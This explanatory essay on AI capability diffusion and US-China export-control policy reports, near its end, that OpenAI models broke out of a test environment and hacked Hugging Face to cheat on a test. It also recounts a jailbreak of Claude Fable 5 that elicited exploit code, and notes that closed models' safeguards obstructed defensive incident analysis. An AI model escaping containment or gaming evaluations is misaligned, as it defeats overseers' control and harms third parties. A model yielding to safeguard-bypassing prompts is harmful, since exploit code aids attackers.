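# How fast AI capabilities spread, and how beliefs about it shape AI policy

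## What it means for an AI capability to spread, and how its speed is measured

An AI capability spreads when an ability that first appeared in one of the world's best models reaches other developers and users. Governments can try to influence this process by restricting exports of the chips that train AI models, requiring a licence before a release, discouraging the publication of models, or pausing the development of stronger ones. How well any of these measures works depends on how fast abilities spread, and people who argue about the measures often disagree about that speed without saying so.

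In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in an interview that China was using every available avenue to stay six to eight months behind the United States (Froman, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). He proposes cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, estimated the lag at three to six months in 2025 (PC Gamer, *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*) and argued at the time against overly strict limits on hardware exports (Tom's Hardware, *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*). When Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks cited it as a reason for light regulation at home and a "pro-export" policy abroad (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks'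 case against AI regulation*, 2026).

McGuire's and Sacks's estimates of the lag are close, but they disagree about what affects it. McGuire thinks the lag is short because American chips and model outputs leak to China, so stopping the leaks would lengthen it. Sacks thinks American restrictions mostly slow Americans down, so more restrictions would shorten it. A better measurement of today's lag would not settle this disagreement, since both beliefs are consistent with a lag of a few months.

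### Who gets the capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model's parameters, or "weights", are the numbers set during training that determine what it does. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and customers send requests to the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open source is a stricter condition, because its standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement.

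The difference matters to policy because a company controls access to a closed model. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of companies that can check who their users are and filter what their models do. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights anyone may copy, and McGuire adds that a user who has the weights can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily.

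A capability can spread to open-weight models, to developers in other countries, and to small actors such as a criminal group or one person with a good computer, and it may reach them at different times. Moonshot had Kimi K3 by 16 July 2026. Eleven days later it posted the weights, which let anyone with the right hardware run the model. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and McGuire notes that it is too large for a laptop or desktop and has to run on specialised chips in the cloud. Small actors could therefore rent access to K3 but not run it privately at home. To do that, they must wait for smaller models to catch up, which has so far taken a year or less according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

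Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Spread and adoption

Writers on AI use "diffusion" to mean both the spread of a capability and adoption, or how widely people use AI. The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule issued in January 2025 and withdrawn within months, dealt with the spread of chips and models abroad. *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months* (Zuhair) reports that Sacks, who wants American technology sold widely, complained that the rule had made diffusion a bad word. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) refers to adoption when it says that national success depends on how widely and safely AI "diffuses into industry".

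This double meaning can mislead readers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, warned that new military capabilities "will not diffuse slowly", because a government that controls a model could field it within weeks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that general-purpose technologies take far longer to spread through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to change how militaries operate. Both sides are talking about adoption, so a reader could accept Ding's timetable and still expect open models to match today's frontier within months.

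Ding's example of cloud computing shows that a country can have a technology and still use it far less than a rival does. China has a giant provider in Alibaba Cloud, yet its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate. The Anthropic paper also treats model intelligence and domestic adoption as separate fronts of competition. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* makes the same distinction, putting China's top models "several months or more" behind while describing a national drive to get AI into factories, hospitals and schools.

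Misuse depends little on how widely an economy has adopted AI. A gang that wants to break into a hospital's network needs only one copy of a capable model, and it can attack while the hospital is still deciding whether to buy AI.

### A moving frontier and a fixed ability

Even apart from adoption, the question of how fast a capability spreads combines two questions. One is how far a follower trails the frontier, which keeps moving. The other is how long a fixed ability, such as building a working software exploit unaided, takes to become cheap and common.

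The policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes AI policies by what they target. Some target the frontier, meaning whichever models are best at the time. Others target a fixed capability, meaning a set level of danger, such as a model's ability to help a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The distinction matters because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

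Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. For dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, she would rather use the delay before the capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences.

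Most published figures concern the frontier question and measure the backward lag, which is the age of the closed model that today's best follower matches. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Policymakers usually need the forward lag, which is how long followers will take to match today's best closed model. The two lags are the same length only if followers keep pace with the leaders, and nobody can measure the forward lag until followers have caught up with that model.

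The measured lag also depends on the choice of test and starting date. Clark reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the open model GLM-5.2 about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack with many steps. The count usually starts when a closed model is released, but Froman says the leading American companies are holding back their most advanced models. An ability may therefore exist well before its public release.

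### Why abilities get cheaper while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a small model that accounts for both of Toner's cost trends. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Together:

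*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips perform more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. So any given level of investment buys more performance than it did the year before.

The shift, read sideways, shows the access effect, which is that a given level of performance costs less than before. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Read upwards, it shows the performance effect, which is that a given sum buys more performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had introduced both effects earlier, using training data instead of money.

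Pilz and colleagues then trace how an unspecified "Capability X" becomes affordable. At first nobody can afford it. One round of efficiency gains brings it within reach of a large compute investor, a company that spends heavily to push the frontier. A second round brings it within reach of a firm with a moderate budget, and a third within reach of an individual or an academic group. Each round also increases what the large investor can achieve with its budget, so by then it has capabilities well beyond X. Large investors therefore keep finding new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The paper's example is GPT-4, the first training run above 10²⁵ operations, which showed abilities in mathematics and coding that were new at the time.

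The basic model makes three deliberate simplifications: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and each actor can use only models it has trained itself. Allowing budgets to grow widens the leaders' advantage, because AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and most of the increase came from the largest investors. Allowing unequal access to efficiency gains also widens it, because frontier companies have become reluctant to publish their methods. A performance ceiling narrows the advantage, because once the best system has almost no room to improve, further efficiency gains mainly help those behind it. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

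The performance effect matters for frontier targets, and the access effect matters for fixed ones. Even if a leader keeps its lead forever, Capability X will still reach the individual. The leader's better model may help defenders cope. Pilz and colleagues think this is plausible in cybersecurity but much less certain in biology, where even a superior model may not help find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

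### How long a follower waits

The access effect also gives a rough waiting time. Suppose a capability first took *C* operations to train, and better algorithms divide the requirement by *e* each year. (Here *e* is just an annual rate, such as 3, and has nothing to do with the mathematical constant.) After *t* years the capability takes *C*/*e*ᵗ operations. A follower with 1/*k* of the original compute can train it once *e*ᵗ has grown to *k*, which happens after

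*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*e*) years.

| Follower's share of the original compute | Wait if *e* = 3 | Wait if *e* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Pilz and colleagues cite an older estimate that the compute required for image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, *e* is about 2.5, and a follower with a hundredth of the compute would wait five years.

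Because of the logarithm, each tenfold cut in a follower's compute adds the same delay, however much the follower had to begin with. That delay is 2.1 years at *e* = 3 and one year at *e* = 10, so someone who believes the faster rate should expect chip controls to buy about half as much time as someone who believes the slower one, even if they agree about smuggling. The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. If it grows *g*-fold a year, the wait falls to ln(*k*)/ln(*e* × *g*), so a follower who starts with a hundredth of the compute and doubles it annually waits 2.6 years at *e* = 3 instead of 4.2. Even on a flat budget, *g* is about 1.4 if chips double their performance per dollar every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues report for AI processors.

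The formula can also be used to estimate a follower's compute from its lag. A follower four months behind would be expected to have about 70% of the leader's compute if *e* = 3, and a little under half if *e* = 10. Chinese developers say they are badly short of compute, yet they trail by only months. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

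The formula's main limitation is that it covers only followers who train the capability from scratch. McGuire describes distillation, in which developers send a rival's model hundreds of thousands or even millions of queries and recover a good part of its expensive training, though not all of it. Stealing the weights gives a follower the full capability. An open release is irreversible and makes the capability available immediately to anyone with the hardware to run the model. Small actors are then limited by the cost of running the model rather than the compute needed to train it.

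### What a constant lag can hide

The same lag in months can represent very different amounts of progress. The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete, an approach set out in its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a person with little or no prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire.

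In early 2025 METR found that this length was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. An earlier post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, described the faster pace and predicted that it would ease in 2026 or 2027, but it had not eased by November 2026.

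If the leader is *L* months ahead and task length doubles every *D* months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the follower can. For a four-month lag, that is about 1.5 times as long at the old pace and 2.2 times at the new, faster one. If the follower can manage ten-hour tasks, the leader can manage fifteen-hour tasks at the old pace and roughly twenty-two-hour tasks at the new one, even though the lag is the same. That difference may matter a great deal between rival states, which care about relative strength. Someone defending a power grid still has four months before a given ability spreads, but at the new pace must prepare for more new abilities in that time.

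Mozilla did a similar calculation in September 2026. It measured a lag of about 4.4 months and calculated that closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open models did, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. It estimated that the task length open models could handle was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At that rate, open models would reach the closed models' current level in about three months. This forward lag would be shorter than the 4.4-month backward lag, so the gap would be closing. But if the doubling time for closed models is 3.6 months, as METR reported two months later, the gap is widening.

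## The case that export controls can hold a lead

Supporters of export controls mostly accept that the lag is short today, but they think policy can lengthen it. Anthropic makes the fullest case in its May 2026 paper *2028*, which describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese developers are still only a few months behind.

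The argument is that a model's capability depends on computing power, and American and allied companies make nearly all the best chips. Chinese developers have talent, data and cheap electricity, but too few chips. According to Anthropic, they stay close to American developers by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. If governments stopped all three, the chip shortage would begin to set Chinese developers back.

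Even in the scenario Anthropic hopes for, China gets every capability a year or two late. Anthropic wants that time so that democracies can set the norms for powerful AI, and so that a close race does not push companies to skip safety tests. The delay would do less to keep capabilities from small groups. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers would slow those too. But Amazon's open-weight Ergo is also only months behind the frontier, and controls on China would not slow it.

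### From chips to capability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to one of OpenAI's. He begins with scaling laws, the finding that more training compute brings smoothly better results. As an illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of any given result about fourfold a year. But companies spend the savings on stronger models, so their demand for chips keeps growing. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

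DeepSeek's success therefore did not trouble Amodei. Its V3 model performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. On his account, a model built a year later should have cost about a quarter as much, and he estimated that V3 was also weaker by a factor of two, so even an eightfold saving would have been on trend. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He thought export controls could never stop a purchase of that size, but that $10 billion or $100 billion worth of chips would be hard to hide.

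Developers also need chips to serve their customers and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. David Feith of the Hudson Institute made this point to Congress in June 2026, and it is central to the argument of Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the think tank RAND. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to factory equipment, because a firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product but cannot make many or reach a large market.

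Heim's prediction therefore differs from Anthropic's. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to draw level with American ones within the year, but thought the United States would keep its real advantage because it owned far more chips and better ones. Kimi K3 roughly fits Heim's argument. Anthropic's argument depends on the gap between the best models widening.

### How large the compute gap is

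Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), which multiplied each company's expected chip output by the performance in its published roadmap. To be generous to Huawei, McGuire assumed for these figures that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Under his median assumptions, the computing power Huawei produces is less than 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027.

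The generous assumption for 2025 was about right. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, and it expects 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, the 2026 totals are 880,000 and 23 million, which again puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone.

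Those totals compare rated processing speed, which is a better measure for training a model than for running one. Running a model often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory, and Epoch thinks Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's on memory speed per dollar, though China still gets few of these chips. Nvidia, which wants to sell in China, disputes the general picture. A spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware prove that Chinese industry can build competitive systems.

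Comparing the two countries is harder than comparing two companies, because China also holds Nvidia chips and American developers also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. These counts understate the gap, since the American chips are better. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of advanced chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

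Anthropic also quotes a study that gives the United States roughly 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens its restrictions. The closest published match is the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which modelled who would get the chips made in 2026. It put the American advantage at 11.2 to 11.7 times if Washington banned exports and China smuggled 4% of American output, so Anthropic's figure, if this is its source, assumes some smuggling. The advantage was 31 times under a ban with no smuggling, and 4 times with moderate sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of a leading Nvidia chip.

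The formula for a follower's wait, ln(*k*)/ln(*e*), turns these ratios into rough delays. The last column uses Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual improvement.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage (*k*) | Wait if *e* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 | 10 months |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, with B30A sales | 4 | 12 months |
| AI Futures Project | Share of advanced chips, 2024 | 5 | 14 months |
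| Bogaart and colleagues | Compute delivered since 2022 | 7 | 17 months |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, export ban with smuggling | 11 | 21 months |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, export ban without smuggling | 31 | 30 months |

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but an elevenfold advantage gives a wait of 21 months, which is within that range. This result is fragile, because the wait would shrink to 14 months if China's own compute doubled every year. The wait grows with the logarithm of the advantage, so ending smuggling altogether would almost triple the advantage but add only nine months.

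The table also raises a difficulty for Anthropic. A five- to sevenfold advantage should already produce a lag of more than a year, but most current estimates are between three and eight months. Anthropic would say that smuggling, rented chips and distillation make up the difference. But a developer can put most of its chips into one model, so the relevant comparison is with a single American rival rather than between national averages. Amodei's factor of two or three for DeepSeek gives a lag of six to ten months even without distillation, close to the seven to ten he observed. That favours Heim's version of the argument. Amodei did expect the gap between companies to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and if it has, smuggling, rented chips and distillation would have to account for more of the short lag.

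### Whether the advantage compounds

Anthropic thinks a lead in compute would reinforce itself. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. This cycle should speed up as models do more of the research. Amodei was more guarded in 2025, when he said it was possible that a temporary lead could become durable.

In the formula, compounding means a smaller *e* for the follower if the leader keeps its discoveries secret, because the follower then has to rely on its own slower progress. At *e* = 3 instead of 4, the follower needs 26 months rather than 21 to make up an elevenfold disadvantage. If the discoveries leak, both sides speed up together and the extra delay disappears.

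Critics of the controls think they backfire, because scarcity forces Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek is the usual example, and Amodei himself called its engineering innovations genuine and impressive. Anthropic replies that Chinese innovations have so far not made up for the missing chips, and that better algorithms are a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If a Chinese laboratory finds a way to double what each chip achieves, an American laboratory with eleven times as many chips can adopt the same method and keep its elevenfold advantage.

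Anthropic's reply to the scarcity objection works as long as ideas travel from China to America, but the compounding argument requires that they do not travel the other way. Both can be true if Chinese laboratories publish their methods and American ones keep theirs secret, and American companies have become more secretive. Anthropic notes, though, that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary too. If their methods also become secret, the reply gets weaker.

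Amodei also argues that DeepSeek was never very short of chips, so the controls cannot have been the main reason it innovated. This seems right, but it means that DeepSeek's early models are poor evidence for either side about what a severe shortage does.

Another version of the objection concerns chips rather than algorithms. Elly Rostoum, writing for the policy institute CEPA in August 2026, argues that restrictions give American companies "a handful of years" and push China to build frontier technology without American input. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the controls. Epoch's projections are compatible with both views. They show Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory falling from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Huawei's chips remaining three to four years behind until at least 2030.

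Rostoum also calls compute "the deciding factor" in the competition, so her view is closer to Anthropic's than it first appears. Everything in Anthropic's scenarios would happen within a handful of years. They disagree about whether an advantage held for that long would have any permanent effect. That depends on whether the advantage compounds, and Anthropic explains how this could happen but does not measure it.

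### The chip rules from 2022 to now

The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, when it barred exports to China of any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia could still sell the H800 there until October 2023, when new limits covered that chip too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes that revision as an effort to close loopholes. The United States added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking tools, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and China struggles to replace the chips it cannot buy without the most advanced of those tools.

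The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened its own controls on chip sales to China. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. On 8 December 2025, the administration said it would approve sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

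McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Exports have not reached that scale. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that they had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The pace may pick up, since Kessler has pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

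It is unclear how many more chips China would buy if it could. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that both limited capital and the controls hold back Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get the chips. If Chan is right, part of the compute gap would remain without export controls.

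The US government tightened access to chips abroad while it was loosening limits on H200 sales. Anthropic had complained in May that US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A rule addressing this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, a small fraction of what DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

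Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The early effects look substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

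### What the forecast depends on

Anthropic claims that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the United States and its allies act against both illicit access to compute and distillation. It blames the lag of a few months under the old rules on gaps in those rules, so neither that lag nor the example of Kimi K3 refutes its claim.

The argument holds only if leaks account for most of the followers' success and governments can close them faster than developers find new ones. A large compute gap does not prove either condition. The claim may also become impossible to test, because supporters can blame any short lag on whichever leak remains open. The November rule makes it somewhat easier to test. If Chinese developers lose access to rented chips in 2027 and their new models still arrive a few months after the American ones, supporters will be able to blame only smuggling and distillation.

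Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls. Chinese open-weight models compete with its paid service, and distillation copies its products. It also competes for chips, and the Institute for Progress points out that exports to China can leave fewer for American customers when supply is tight. McGuire, Epoch and the Institute for Progress calculated the figures for the compute gap, but the lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own estimate and deserves more caution.

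## The case that denial fails and open weights should stay free

Opponents of denial think AI capabilities reach rivals whatever Washington withholds, so blocking one route only means they spread by another. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make this case in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* and add that denial makes American companies lose customers and trust. They published it on 1 July 2026, the day after the US government stopped trying to keep two American AI models from foreigners.

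Some critics call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Like other critics, they suspect the controls backfired. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models.

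This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how wide the gap would be without the controls, and not all estimates of the actual gap have been falling. Sacks put it at three to six months in 2025 but at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. OpenRouter's figures show which models developers choose when they have many options, and a cheap model can get much of that usage while being well behind the best models in capability.

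The argument about trust does not depend on those figures. Foreign companies and governments build their own products on commercial AI models, and if Washington can cut off access overnight, they have a reason to choose a supplier outside its control. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think already build on Alibaba's Qwen. They also warn that barring foreigners from the best American models would shut out most engineers at the laboratories that build them, since up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because some of them have become citizens.

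Neither author opposes regulation. They would keep American models available to the world and review them more strictly at home, as China does. Developers in China had filed more than 700 models with the regulator by the end of 2025.

Supporters of chip sales reason in a similar way. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the chip controls had failed and had spurred Chinese competitors. Two months later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told CNBC that America should sell China enough chips to keep its developers hooked on American technology. Both men assumed that Chinese substitutes would arrive soon enough to matter. Epoch projects that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

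### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

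The government learned of this and, on 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official explained that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

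The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Security researchers, including some from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, asked Lutnick to reverse a decision they called "dangerous" for people defending the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026).

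On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

In between, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the government earlier access to future models and trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also repeated the Amazon test on weaker models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld from foreigners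 an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

### What GLM-5.2 is evidence of

The Chinese company Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights for anyone to download on 16 June, four days after it, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also dates the release to 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who call the release "the market's reply", write that anyone could download the model the day after the order, but only subscribers had access then.

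Z.ai cannot have built a model with 753 billion parameters in four days, let alone one. Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* points out that Z.ai had also used a staged launch for GLM-5.1 in March. The order may have influenced the advertising, since Z.ai promised "no regional limits", but the model would almost certainly have appeared that month anyway. Its release shows how close behind Z.ai already was, but doesn't show what effect the order had.

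CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But it fell short of the withdrawn models' most dangerous abilities. CAISI ran ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview 57%. Z.ai did not come near Mythos Preview until September, with a new model, GLM-5.3.

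A four-month lag is short, but longer than the few weeks the officials wanted, so GLM-5.2 does not show that their plan was hopeless. Anthropic makes a better objection, which is that the particular ability that alarmed the officials had already spread.

The loss of trust is plausible but hard to measure. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate, but both companies had products to sell. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't count the customers who left American suppliers because of the order, and the growth on OpenRouter began long before the order.

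### What people gain from open weights

A person can want open weights to stay legal without believing that denial fails. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations made that case in a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. A business that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data private, can adapt the model to its work, and does not depend on one supplier. Companies that cannot afford to train a model can still build on one, and the extra competition lowers prices. According to Willison, most providers in June 2026 charged $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) written by GLM-5.2, while GPT-5.5 cost $30.

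Researchers also need models whose inner workings they can examine. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

An incident in July 2026 became the main example of how open weights help defenders. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to cheat on the test. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards interfered because the request contained real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to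 anyone.

The looser restrictions that helped Hugging Face would also help a criminal. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits, and it never refused. Developers of closed models can also serve defenders by verifying their identities, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, although the victim of an attack may not have time to apply. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models with few restrictions, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them.

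Open weights can also bring influence to the country whose models people use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warned in March that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the world's users, and with them the power to set technical standards. Lauryn Williams (2026) likewise thinks that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative, as she writes in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* for CSIS. Simon Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make developing its own safer open models a national priority.

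The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China raised the same worry about influence in a joint report that November. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They noted that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They too recommended building an American alternative.

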